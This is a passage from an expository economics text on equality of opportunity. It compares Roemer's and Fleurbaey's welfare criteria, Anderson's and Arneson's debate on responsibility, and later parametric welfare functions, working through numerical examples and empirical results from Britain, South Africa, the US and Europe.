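| Egalitarian equivalence, reference type A | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Egalitarian equivalence, reference type B | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Conditional equality, reference low effort | 15 | 25 | 15 | 45 |
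| Conditional equality, reference high effort | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 |

A planner committed to compensation must rank the second row above the third, because it closes the gaps at both effort levels without changing the average at either. A planner committed to liberal reward must rank the third above the second, because each type has 50 in total in both rows but its members receive equal transfers only in the third. So no one can consistently accept both principles. A similar pair of distributions exists whenever market incomes are not additively separable.

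The usual liberal response is to relax one of the principles. Under egalitarian equivalence, the planner keeps compensation in full and applies liberal reward only to a reference type. For each person, she calculates the transfer that would give a member of the reference type who made the same effort that person's actual income, and she tries to equalise these hypothetical transfers. With A as the reference type, everyone is as well off as a member of A who made the same effort and received 10. Under conditional equality, she keeps liberal reward in full and compensates only at a reference level of effort. With low effort as the reference, people who made little effort all have 15, but the hard workers of type B have 45 and those of type A have 25.

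How much inequality remains depends heavily on the reference type. Someone who works hard gains 10 if the reference is type A and 30 if it is type B, and there is no obvious reason to choose one over the other. The planner could use an average type instead, but that is also a choice about how much to reward effort.

Conditional equality also conflicts with Roemer's axiom Dom. With low effort as the reference, its lowest incomes are 15 and 25. Egalitarian equivalence with reference type A raises them to 20 and 30, so every increasing Γ ranks that distribution higher.

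Egalitarian equivalence does fit into Roemer's framework, as he showed in 2012. Let m*(p) be the market income of the reference type at rank p. The planner raises the lowest hypothetical transfer, which is the lowest value of v_t(p, φ) − m*(p) over all types and ranks. At each rank, the lowest value belongs to the type with the lowest outcome, so she maximises

min_p [L(p, φ) − m*(p)].

This score depends only on the envelope, so it is a special case of Γ. Like maximin, it satisfies Dom only in part, since an improvement at ranks other than the lowest leaves the score unchanged. If the reference type would earn 0, 3 and 6 at the three ranks, policy 2 scores 1 and policy 3 scores 4, so the planner chooses policy 3. If the reference type would earn the same at every rank, the planner follows ordinary maximin and chooses policy 2. The reference type's market incomes thus determine how much inequality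 across ranks the planner accepts, as ρ does in the power means.

### Do market rewards have moral standing?

Roemer objects to this use of market incomes in liberal reward because he sees no reason to think that the market's reward for effort is just. The pay for an extra hour of work depends on the available technology, who owns capital and how many other people offer the same skill. A translator's pay may double because half her competitors emigrated, although she works no harder. Someone who divides her income into effort and circumstances would hardly credit her effort with the whole increase. In the example with types A and B, the market also rewards the same effort with 10 in one type and 30 in the other, so there is no single market reward for effort that a planner could respect, even if she wanted to.

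In his 2012 reply, Fleurbaey derived liberal reward from the theory of fair division, which studies how to share goods among people with different tastes. He did not defend the market as such. When people have equal claims to resources, a natural solution is to give them equal shares to use as they like. Equal inheritances for people of equal ability are an example. Anne may choose long hours and a high income and Paul short hours and a low one, but neither would prefer the other's combination, because each could have chosen it. The wage matters here because it is what an hour's work produces, and both can sell their work on the same terms.

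He also appeals to neutrality. A government that taxes Anne's earnings to supplement Paul's favours people who like leisure, and one that subsidises long hours favours people who like consumption. A government that gives both the same resources takes no side between their ways of life. The utilitarian planner is neutral only about inequality of the outcome. When some people's outcomes respond more to money than others', she gives those people more, as with the two pupils.

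The argument from fair division is strongest when people differ only in their tastes. It helps little when they also differ in ability, because equal shares of what nobody produced then leave unequal opportunities, and the planner has to choose a reference type. A more basic disagreement is about whether people are responsible for their tastes. In Roemer's tax example everyone earns the same wage, so a liberal planner who treats ambition as a taste would not tax earnings. Roemer's planner taxes them at a third because ambition is lower, on average, in the worst-off type. If upbringing causes that gap, equal budgets are not neutral between the types, since one of them has learned to expect less from its own efforts. But this reply does not apply within a type. If the planner uses ρ below 1, she taxes ambition within types because of her view about how much inequality is acceptable, and Fleurbaey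 can fairly ask her to defend that view.

### Is the theory harsh to people who make little effort?

The opposite worry is that holding people responsible for their choices leaves too much inequality in place. Anderson's influential *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) criticizes what she calls luck egalitarianism, the view that justice should correct for bad luck but not for bad choices, and lists Roemer among its supporters. One of her cases is an uninsured driver who makes an illegal turn, causes an accident and ends up on a respirator. On the strict version of the doctrine, which she finds in the work of the philosopher Eric Rakowski, the driver would lose his claim of justice to further treatment once a court found him at fault. If he survived with a disability, society would not owe him guide dogs or ramps either. She grants that officials would have good practical reasons to treat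 him anyway, but she thinks these reasons miss the point because the doctrine is wrong about what he is owed.

Anderson also considers people who care for children or sick relatives without pay. They choose this work, often because they believe it is their duty, and the choice leaves many of them poor and dependent on someone else's wage. She cites Roemer's account of Arneson and Cohen's view, which holds that society owes people nothing extra for following a self-sacrificing path because it owes no compensation for moral views.

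She makes a partial exception for Roemer, writing that he and Cohen are the only luck egalitarians who question the opportunities that markets create. Roemer's version of market socialism would share the returns to capital equally among households, which she expects would prevent debt bondage and sweatshop labour. But she complains that both men, as heirs of Marx, concentrate on wage workers and neglect unpaid carers.

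Roemer's measure of effort helps carers more than she allows. If sex is on the list of circumstances, and women earn less than men because they do most of the caring, women are not held responsible for the average difference in earnings. A woman in the middle of her type's earnings distribution has a claim to as much as a man in the middle of his. But the measure does not help a man who gives up work to nurse his mother, or a woman who does much more caring than most women, because their low earnings count as low effort.

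Roemer mainly replies, as he does to the charge of intrusiveness, that policies need not depend on how much effort each person makes. No official decides whether the driver deserves his respirator. Averaging over ranks also makes Roemer's planner less severe than Rakowski's doctrine, under which people have no claim to compensation for the results of their free choices. The planner counts a year of life for a reckless driver the same as a year for a careful one, if both are on the envelope. Liberal reward, by contrast, leaves the consequences of a bad choice with the person who made it.

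However, a planner can choose a harsh policy without judging anyone. A planner with ρ = 1 chooses policy 3 over policy 2, although it leaves the poorest people worse off. If there is only one type, she also levies no tax, even if the least ambitious are destitute. A lower ρ makes both results less harsh. At ρ = 0 or below, a policy scores zero if a positive share of ranks has an outcome of zero, however well the other ranks do, so it loses to any policy that gives everyone a positive outcome. This rules out complete destitution among the worst-off types, though an outcome just above zero is still possible if the gains elsewhere are large enough.

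Anderson wants a guarantee rather than a heavier weight. Under her theory, democratic equality, citizens have a lifelong claim to whatever they need to function as equals, such as health care, education and a decent income. Even people who have been imprudent keep this claim, but it has conditions. In Anderson (1999), a reply to her critics, she expects adults who are able to work and can find a job to contribute in return for a decent income, and caring for dependants counts as a contribution. An alcoholic who keeps selling his medical supplies to buy drink may lose access to them until he shows good faith, provided he has a real chance of rehabilitation.

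Arneson (1999) objected that such a guarantee is too strict, because no amount of money can bring some people up to the threshold, and bringing others up to it would cost far too much. He also objected that the guarantee gives no reason to care how resources are distributed above the threshold, for example whether a tax falls on the very rich or on people just getting by. Anderson answered that the guarantee is an ideal that permits exceptions at the margin, and that inequality above the threshold matters when the rich can use their money to buy political influence or oppress others.

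### Priority adjusted for responsibility

Arneson's *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (*Ethics*, 2000) proposes an alternative that combines both concerns in a single scale. Prioritarians judge a benefit by its size and by how badly off the recipient is. In the "responsibility-catering" version, a benefit also matters more if the recipient is less responsible for being badly off. Arneson concedes that a full theory would have to define responsibility and set the weights.

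He argues for the third factor with a rescue in a national park. A team can save only one of three groups, and the risks to the rescuers and the number of lives saved are the same for each:

- schoolchildren on an outing whom a blizzard has caught by surprise;
- experienced climbers who chose a hazardous route;
- tourists who ignored the rangers' warnings and got drunk on the way.

The park is about to close for good, so the decision cannot affect how future visitors behave. Arneson takes it as obvious that the climbers and tourists have a weaker claim than the children.

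Anderson agrees about whom to rescue first but explains it differently. She argues that society has special duties to children, and that when there are too few rescuers it is reasonable to rescue people who kept the rules before those who broke them. If there are enough rescuers, she thinks it would be unjust to leave anyone on the mountain, and that reckless people should be rescued and then fined. Arneson's principle would normally lead to the same rescue, since a life is a very large benefit and the discount for responsibility is finite. Anderson and Arneson disagree about smaller benefits and scarce ones.

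Transplants are a case of the second kind. Anderson supports giving a liver to whoever will gain the most years of life from it, even if that person is an alcoholic and the other patient has hepatitis through no fault of his own. She argues that judging which dying patient led the more virtuous life would violate their privacy and dignity. Arneson's theory gives the innocent patient extra weight, but he accepts that a policy may have to ignore responsibility when information about it is too costly to collect.

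For two patients of the same disadvantaged type, Roemer's planner with ρ = 1 would side with Anderson, because she maximises the type's total years of life regardless of who gains them. With a lower ρ she would favour the patient who will otherwise die younger, but would still ignore who is to blame. To follow Arneson she would need a Γ whose weights also rise with rank, so that the person who tried harder counts for more when two people have equally low outcomes. Dom permits such a function, but no power mean gives weights of this kind.

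## Can disadvantaged types be given extra weight without absolute priority?

A planner who accepts Dom ignores gains above the lower envelope, whichever Γ she uses. Policy 3 gives both types 4, 7 and 10, while policy 1 gives type A only 2, 4 and 6, so she would choose policy 3 even if a new technology multiplied type B's outcomes under policy 1 by ten. Someone can care a great deal about A's disadvantage and still think that a large enough gain for B would outweigh A's loss.

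Absolute priority also gives very small types great influence. Ferreira and Brunori found that the lower envelope of British incomes in 2009 averaged £1,256 a month, 59% of the population's average. Because some types were small, they recalculated it using enough of the worst-off types at each rank to include at least a tenth of the people there. The average rose to £1,493, or about 70%. This change stops a very small type from determining the result, but everyone above the bottom tenth at each rank still gets no weight. To evaluate economic growth, they propose adding up the mean of mins over all future years, with less weight on distant ones, on condition that nobody's income ever falls below a poverty line. The condition protects poor people of every type, but the planner is still indifferent to gains above the envelope.

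### Narrowing the prioritarian axioms

Prioritarians give the worse off extra but limited weight, but they ignore types, which brings them into conflict with equality of opportunity. Suppose graduates' children earn more on average than labourers' children, but a graduate's son who makes little effort earns 10 and a labourer's daughter who works hard earns 12. A prioritarian must object to transferring 1 from him to her, because he is poorer. An ex ante egalitarian about opportunity must approve, because the transfer narrows the gap between the two types' averages.

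Brunori and colleagues remove the conflict by applying two of the standard axioms to fewer cases:

- **Anonymity.** As for Roemer's planner, the axiom covers exchanges within a type and between whole types, but not between individuals of different types.
- **Transfers.** She objects to transfers between two types if the richer type gains overall and the poorer type loses, whichever of their members pay and receive. The axiom does not cover transfers within a type.

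Under a stronger separability condition, the social planner adds up outcomes both within types and between them. She can then give each unit of outcome more weight the poorer the type.

The same idea works ex post if she replaces types with classes, which Fleurbaey, Peragine and Ramos introduced in 2017. The worst-off person at each rank belongs to the bottom class, the next worst off to the class above, and so on, so the bottom class is the lower envelope. Under policy 4, A has 1, 5 and 18 and B has 7, 8 and 9, so the bottom class has 1, 5 and 9 and the top class has 7, 8 and 18. The table gives total outcomes for each group.

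| Policy | Worse-off type | Better-off type | Bottom class | Top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 42 | 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 15 | 33 |

A planner can give the worse-off group extra weight by counting each unit there w times and each unit in the other group once. If she compares types, she chooses policy 1 when w is below 1.5 and policy 4 when it is higher. If she compares classes, she chooses policy 1 when w is below about 2.3 and policy 3 when it is higher. As w grows without limit, the planner who compares types becomes Van de gaer's, and the planner who compares classes becomes Roemer's.

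Planners who give the worse-off group different weights, w, may still agree on which policy is better. With two groups, the weighted total equals (w − 1) times the worse-off group's total plus the combined total. If one policy has a higher total for the worse-off group and a higher combined total, every planner with w above 1 prefers it. This is why all planners who compare types rank policy 4 above policy 3, whereas those who compare classes disagree about that pair.

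Brunori and colleagues extend this kind of test to any number of groups and to three attitudes towards inequality within a group.

| Attitude to inequality within a group | Value of an extra unit of outcome | When all such planners prefer society X to society Y |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | The same for every member, and higher in a poorer group | X has the higher total for the poorest group, for the two poorest together, and so on |
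| Averse | Higher for a poorer member, and higher in a poorer group | The same holds when they count only the poorest tenth of each group, or any other share |
| No view | Always positive, and higher in a poorer group | When they pool groups in the same order, X has fewer people below any given outcome |

Each attitude can go with types or with classes, which makes six families of welfare functions.

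### A test on South African incomes

Brunori and colleagues applied the tests to a survey that followed South Africans through five rounds from 2008 to 2017. An algorithm divided the adults into five types by race and by their fathers' education and occupation. More than half belonged to the poorest type, African and Coloured people (Coloured is a South African racial category) whose fathers had little education. This type's average income rose by 43%, from 1,510 to 2,164 rand a month at constant prices. The average income of the richest type, white and Asian people, rose by only 3%, from 11,867 to 12,218 rand.

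Five rounds make ten pairs of years to compare. The next table shows how many pairs each test could rank.

| Welfare functions | Pairs ranked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prioritarian | 8 |
| Types, neutral within types | 9 |
| Types, averse | 8 |
| Classes, neutral within classes | 8 |
| Classes, averse | 7 |
| Types or classes, no view | 4 |

Every test that ranked a pair put the later year first, so the approaches never contradicted each other. Brunori and colleagues conclude that, in this case, bringing personal responsibility into prioritarianism made little difference, except for planners with no view about inequality within groups.

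The approaches are likely to agree in South Africa, though. Its types differ so much in income that a transfer to a poorer type is usually also a transfer to a poorer person, and all four poorer types gained far more than the richest one in percentage terms. The approaches could differ more in a country where types' incomes overlap more.

### One function with one parameter

A ministry that must decide between societies that these tests leave unranked needs a single function. Wienand and colleagues derive one for a planner who compares types. They begin with types of equal size and make five assumptions:

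1. If one type's income distribution improves and no other type's gets worse, society is better.
2. A type with the same distribution in two societies does not affect how they rank.
3. It does not matter which type has which distribution.
4. Replacing the distributions of two types with an even mixture of both never makes society worse.
5. If two societies each give all their types the same distribution, mixing both with a third such society does not change how they rank.

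The mean of mins violates the first two. The last is the axiom behind expected utility, and it leads the planner to value each type by U_t, the average utility of its members' incomes. She then combines these values in a way that favours types with a low U_t. A stronger version of the last assumption, which also covers societies with unequal opportunities, leaves only one formula:

V = −(1/α) ln Σ_t f_t exp(−αU_t),

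where f_t is type t's share of the population and α is the planner's aversion to inequality between types. To allow for types of different sizes, Wienand and colleagues add that copying the whole population leaves welfare unchanged, and so does splitting a type into two parts with the same distribution.

When α is above zero, raising all incomes in proportion leaves the ranking unchanged only if utility is the logarithm of income. With log utility, doubling every income adds the same amount to each U_t, so the gaps between types do not change. If utility were the square root of income, doubling would widen those gaps and make the planner act as if she were more averse to inequality.

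If U_t is the mean log income of type t, then exp(U_t) is the type's geometric mean income, and exp(V) is a power mean of the types' geometric means with exponent −α. If one type has half the geometric mean income of another, a 1% raise counts 2^α times as much per person in the poorer type, which is twice as much at α = 1 and four times as much at α = 2.

Wienand and colleagues describe a society in which 20% of people have rich parents and 80% have poor parents. Everyone earns either 1 or 2. The rich-born have a 0.9 chance of earning 2, and the poor-born a 0.4 chance. U_t is therefore 0.9 × ln 2 ≈ 0.624 for the rich-born and 0.4 × ln 2 ≈ 0.277 for the poor-born. At α = 1,

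V = −ln(0.2 × e^−0.624 + 0.8 × e^−0.277) ≈ 0.338.

The table also shows the income that would give the same welfare if everyone had it, and how much a small percentage raise for a poor-born person counts compared with the same percentage raise for a rich-born one.

| α | V | Equivalent income | Weight of a poor-born person relative to a rich-born one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.347 | 1.41 | 1 |
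| 1 | 0.338 | 1.40 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.313 | 1.37 | 5.7 |
| Limit | 0.277 | 1.32 | Unlimited |

At any finite α the rich-born still count for something. In the limit, only the poor-born do.

V also equals average utility minus a penalty for inequality of opportunity. Average utility here is 0.347, and the penalty is 0.009 at α = 1, 0.033 at α = 5 and approaches 0.069 as α goes to infinity. When α is small, the penalty is roughly α/2 times the variance of U_t across the population.

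Wienand and colleagues call average utility "efficiency", which is a little misleading because the average logarithm of income falls when incomes become more unequal, even within a type. If everyone in the example earned the average income of 1.5, average utility would be 0.405 instead of 0.347. So a planner with α = 0 still dislikes inequality, but she does not care whether it is between types or within them.

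### How this function departs from Roemer's

Because this planner looks at whole types, she can rank two policies in the opposite order from every planner who accepts Dom. Suppose the first policy gives both types 2 at the low rank and 6 at the high rank, while the second gives type A 1 and 16 and type B 4 at both ranks. The lower envelope is higher under the first policy, at 2 and 6 against 1 and 4. But each type's geometric mean is about 3.5 under the first policy and 4 under the second. She prefers the second policy at every value of α because both means are higher and she sees no inequality between the types, even though A's member at the low rank has a quarter of what B's has.

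V depends on each type's population share, so a very small type has little effect on it unless α is large or the type's incomes are extremely low. Roemer's mean of mins ignores population shares, so a small type can affect it as much as a large one.

This planner does not need to measure effort, as is true of other ex ante planners, so she can use ordinary estimates of how children's incomes depend on their parents' incomes.

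### American cohorts and cities

Wienand and colleagues took such estimates from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed American families since 1968. They compared people born in each decade from the 1940s to the 1980s, treating parents' income as the only circumstance. In the 1940s cohort, people whose parents earned 10% more had about 2% more family income in their thirties. The figure was 2.6% for the 1950s cohort, 3.8% for the 1960s cohort and 4.4% for the 1980s cohort.

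Average utility hardly differed between cohorts, while the penalty for inequality of opportunity varied about eight times as much at α = 2. The 1940s cohort ranks first and the 1980s cohort last at every value of α, but the order of the three in between depends on α. The 1960s cohort ranks above the 1950s cohort when α is low and below it when α is high, so a large fall in mobility need not mean a fall in welfare. The rankings are less definite after adjusting for household size, because later cohorts live in smaller households and the adjustment makes their incomes look better.

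Comparisons between places depend on α even more. Wienand and colleagues used tax data on children born between 1980 and 1985 to rank the 50 largest commuting zones (areas around cities where people live and work). Los Angeles ranks 39th on average utility and Bridgeport, Connecticut, 7th. In the limit of absolute priority, Los Angeles ranks above Bridgeport because children from poor families do better in Los Angeles.

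If α can be anything from 0 to 2, only Boston (3rd), Jacksonville (49th) and New Orleans (50th) have a definite rank, and the average zone could occupy 5.6 different ranks. If α can take any value, no zone has a definite rank and the average rises to 17.6. Allowing for sampling error increases these averages to 9.6 and 22.7. A policy maker would have to choose α before identifying the cities that offer their children the best prospects, and economists have no agreed way to choose it.

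### Rankings that need no parameter

The planner could instead accept only the rankings on which all reasonable planners agree. Wienand and colleagues prove that a society with a higher V than another at every value of α also scores higher under a much wider class of functions for combining the types' utilities, though they keep the utility function fixed.

Andreoli and Gravel, in *Evaluating allocations of opportunities*, propose a criterion that doesn't require choosing a parameter. They represent a society as a list of probability distributions, one for each social group, and value every group's expected utility in the same way. They show that all such valuations that are averse to inequality of opportunity rank two societies the same way exactly when the pair passes a test called extended zonotope inclusion. A zonotope is a geometric figure made by adding line segments together, and the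 test checks whether one zonotope contains another. They used the test to compare educational opportunities for different castes and for men and women in 14 Indian states.

As with the South African tests, this approach will leave some pairs of societies unranked. Wienand and colleagues add that it in effect weights all groups equally, which limits its use when groups differ greatly in size.

### Inequality within types as well

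Fleurbaey, Moramarco and Peragine (2024), in *Measuring inequality and welfare when some inequalities matter more than others*, let the planner choose separately how much she dislikes inequality between types and within them. Their motive is that some inequality within types may come from circumstances nobody observed, such as genetic characteristics. They first summarise each type by an equivalent income,

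e_t = ( ∫₀¹ v_t(p, φ)^(1−ω) dp )^(1/(1−ω)),

and then combine the types:

W = ( Σ_t f_t e_t^(1−β) )^(1/(1−β)).

ω is aversion to inequality within types and β is aversion to inequality between them, with β at least as large as ω. They use groups of equal size, so the shares f_t are all equal. When either parameter is 1, the corresponding power mean becomes a geometric mean.

Their main axiom compares two ways of giving a dollar to a rich member of an advantaged type. The dollar can come from a poorer member of the same type, or from the person at that poorer member's rank in a disadvantaged type, who is poorer still. The first transfer may lower welfare, but the second must lower it more.

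If ω is 0, the planner is neutral about inequality within types. If ω equals β, she is an ordinary prioritarian who ignores types. Wienand and colleagues' planner has ω equal to 1 and β equal to 1 + α, so she always has some aversion to inequality within types.

The choice of ω affects whether changes in US incomes count as an improvement in welfare. Fleurbaey and his co-authors divided the US population by ethnic group and followed incomes from 1970 to 2014. Inequality grew within each group, so welfare rose much less than average income. With ω = 0.5 and β = 1, welfare fell between 2000 and 2002 even though average income increased. A planner with the same β who was neutral about inequality within groups would have judged that welfare rose in those years.

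### Weights in tax formulas

Designing an income tax may not require a complete welfare function. Economists who calculate optimal taxes usually derive a welfare weight for each person from such a function. The weight is the value to society of giving that person one more dollar. In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory* (2016), Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva proposed choosing the weights directly, so that they can reflect ideas of fairness that ordinary welfare functions leave out. Weights based on equality of opportunity favour people from disadvantaged backgrounds.

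The tax itself depends only on income. What matters at each income is therefore the average weight of the people who earn it, and this depends on how many of them come from disadvantaged backgrounds. A standard formula for the best tax rate on top incomes is

(1 − G) / (1 − G + ae),

where G is the average weight of top earners divided by that of the whole population, e measures how strongly their incomes respond to taxes, and a is higher when there are fewer very high incomes among them.

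Suppose that half the population but only a fifth of top earners come from disadvantaged backgrounds, and that a is 1.5 and e is 0.25. If only disadvantaged people have any weight, G is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 and the best rate is about 62%. If they have twice the weight of others, G is 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8 and the best rate is about 35%. If half of top earners came from disadvantaged backgrounds, the best rate would be zero under either weighting.

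The government can use these weights to judge whether a small change to an existing tax would be an improvement. The weights need not correspond to any function that ranks all possible societies, so they are not a full substitute for one.

### From a welfare function to a measure of inequality

The economists Kristof Bosmans and Z. Emel Öztürk have shown that a welfare function also yields a measure of inequality of opportunity. The measure is the largest share of total income that a society could give up without losing welfare if a planner distributed the rest ideally. Roemer's degree of opportunity equality, which he bases on the variance of incomes, has no such link to his objective.

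Fleurbaey and colleagues use the same idea, with an equal income for everyone as the ideal. W is the equal income that would give the same welfare as the actual distribution, so the measure is 1 − W/μ, where μ is average income. In the society with rich-born and poor-born people, μ is 1.5. With β = 1 and types weighted by size, the results are as follows.

| ω | W | Share of income that society could give up |
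|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.488 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.451 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 1.414 | 5.7% |

The last row counts all inequality equally. The first row counts only inequality between types. Its figure is 14% of the last row's, and the middle row's is 57%.

Fleurbaey and his co-authors found much the same pattern in France, Germany, Italy and Spain between 2005 and 2019. Inequality between types was rarely more than 20% of total inequality, but with ω = 0.5 the share rose above 50%. They describe this as the share of inequality that a society with such values condemns. The similarity to the simple example suggests that the jump comes mostly from the choice of ω and would appear in many countries. In 2005 Spain had the most unequal incomes of the four but the least inequality between types, so it could rank best or worst depending on ω.

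For Roemer's objective, a distribution is ideal when all types have the same outcomes at each rank. The mean of mins then equals average income, so the measure is one minus the ratio of the mean of mins to the average. For Van de gaer's objective, the same formula uses the min of means. Ferreira and Brunori report both measures for Britain, using the worst-off types that cover at least a tenth of the population. On Roemer's objective, society could have given up about 30% of its income in 2009 and 24% in 2019 without lowering the objective, if the rest had been distributed ideally, so inequality of opportunity fell. On Van de gaer's, the share rose from 15% to 22%.

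Van de gaer's ratio diverged only in the last year, when the average income of the worst-off types dropped. By then one type, non-white people whose mothers had no more than primary education, made up 11.4% of the population and was worse off than every other type across the whole distribution. The two objectives therefore measured nearly the same thing in 2019, and their opposite trends come from their different assessments of Britain in 2009.
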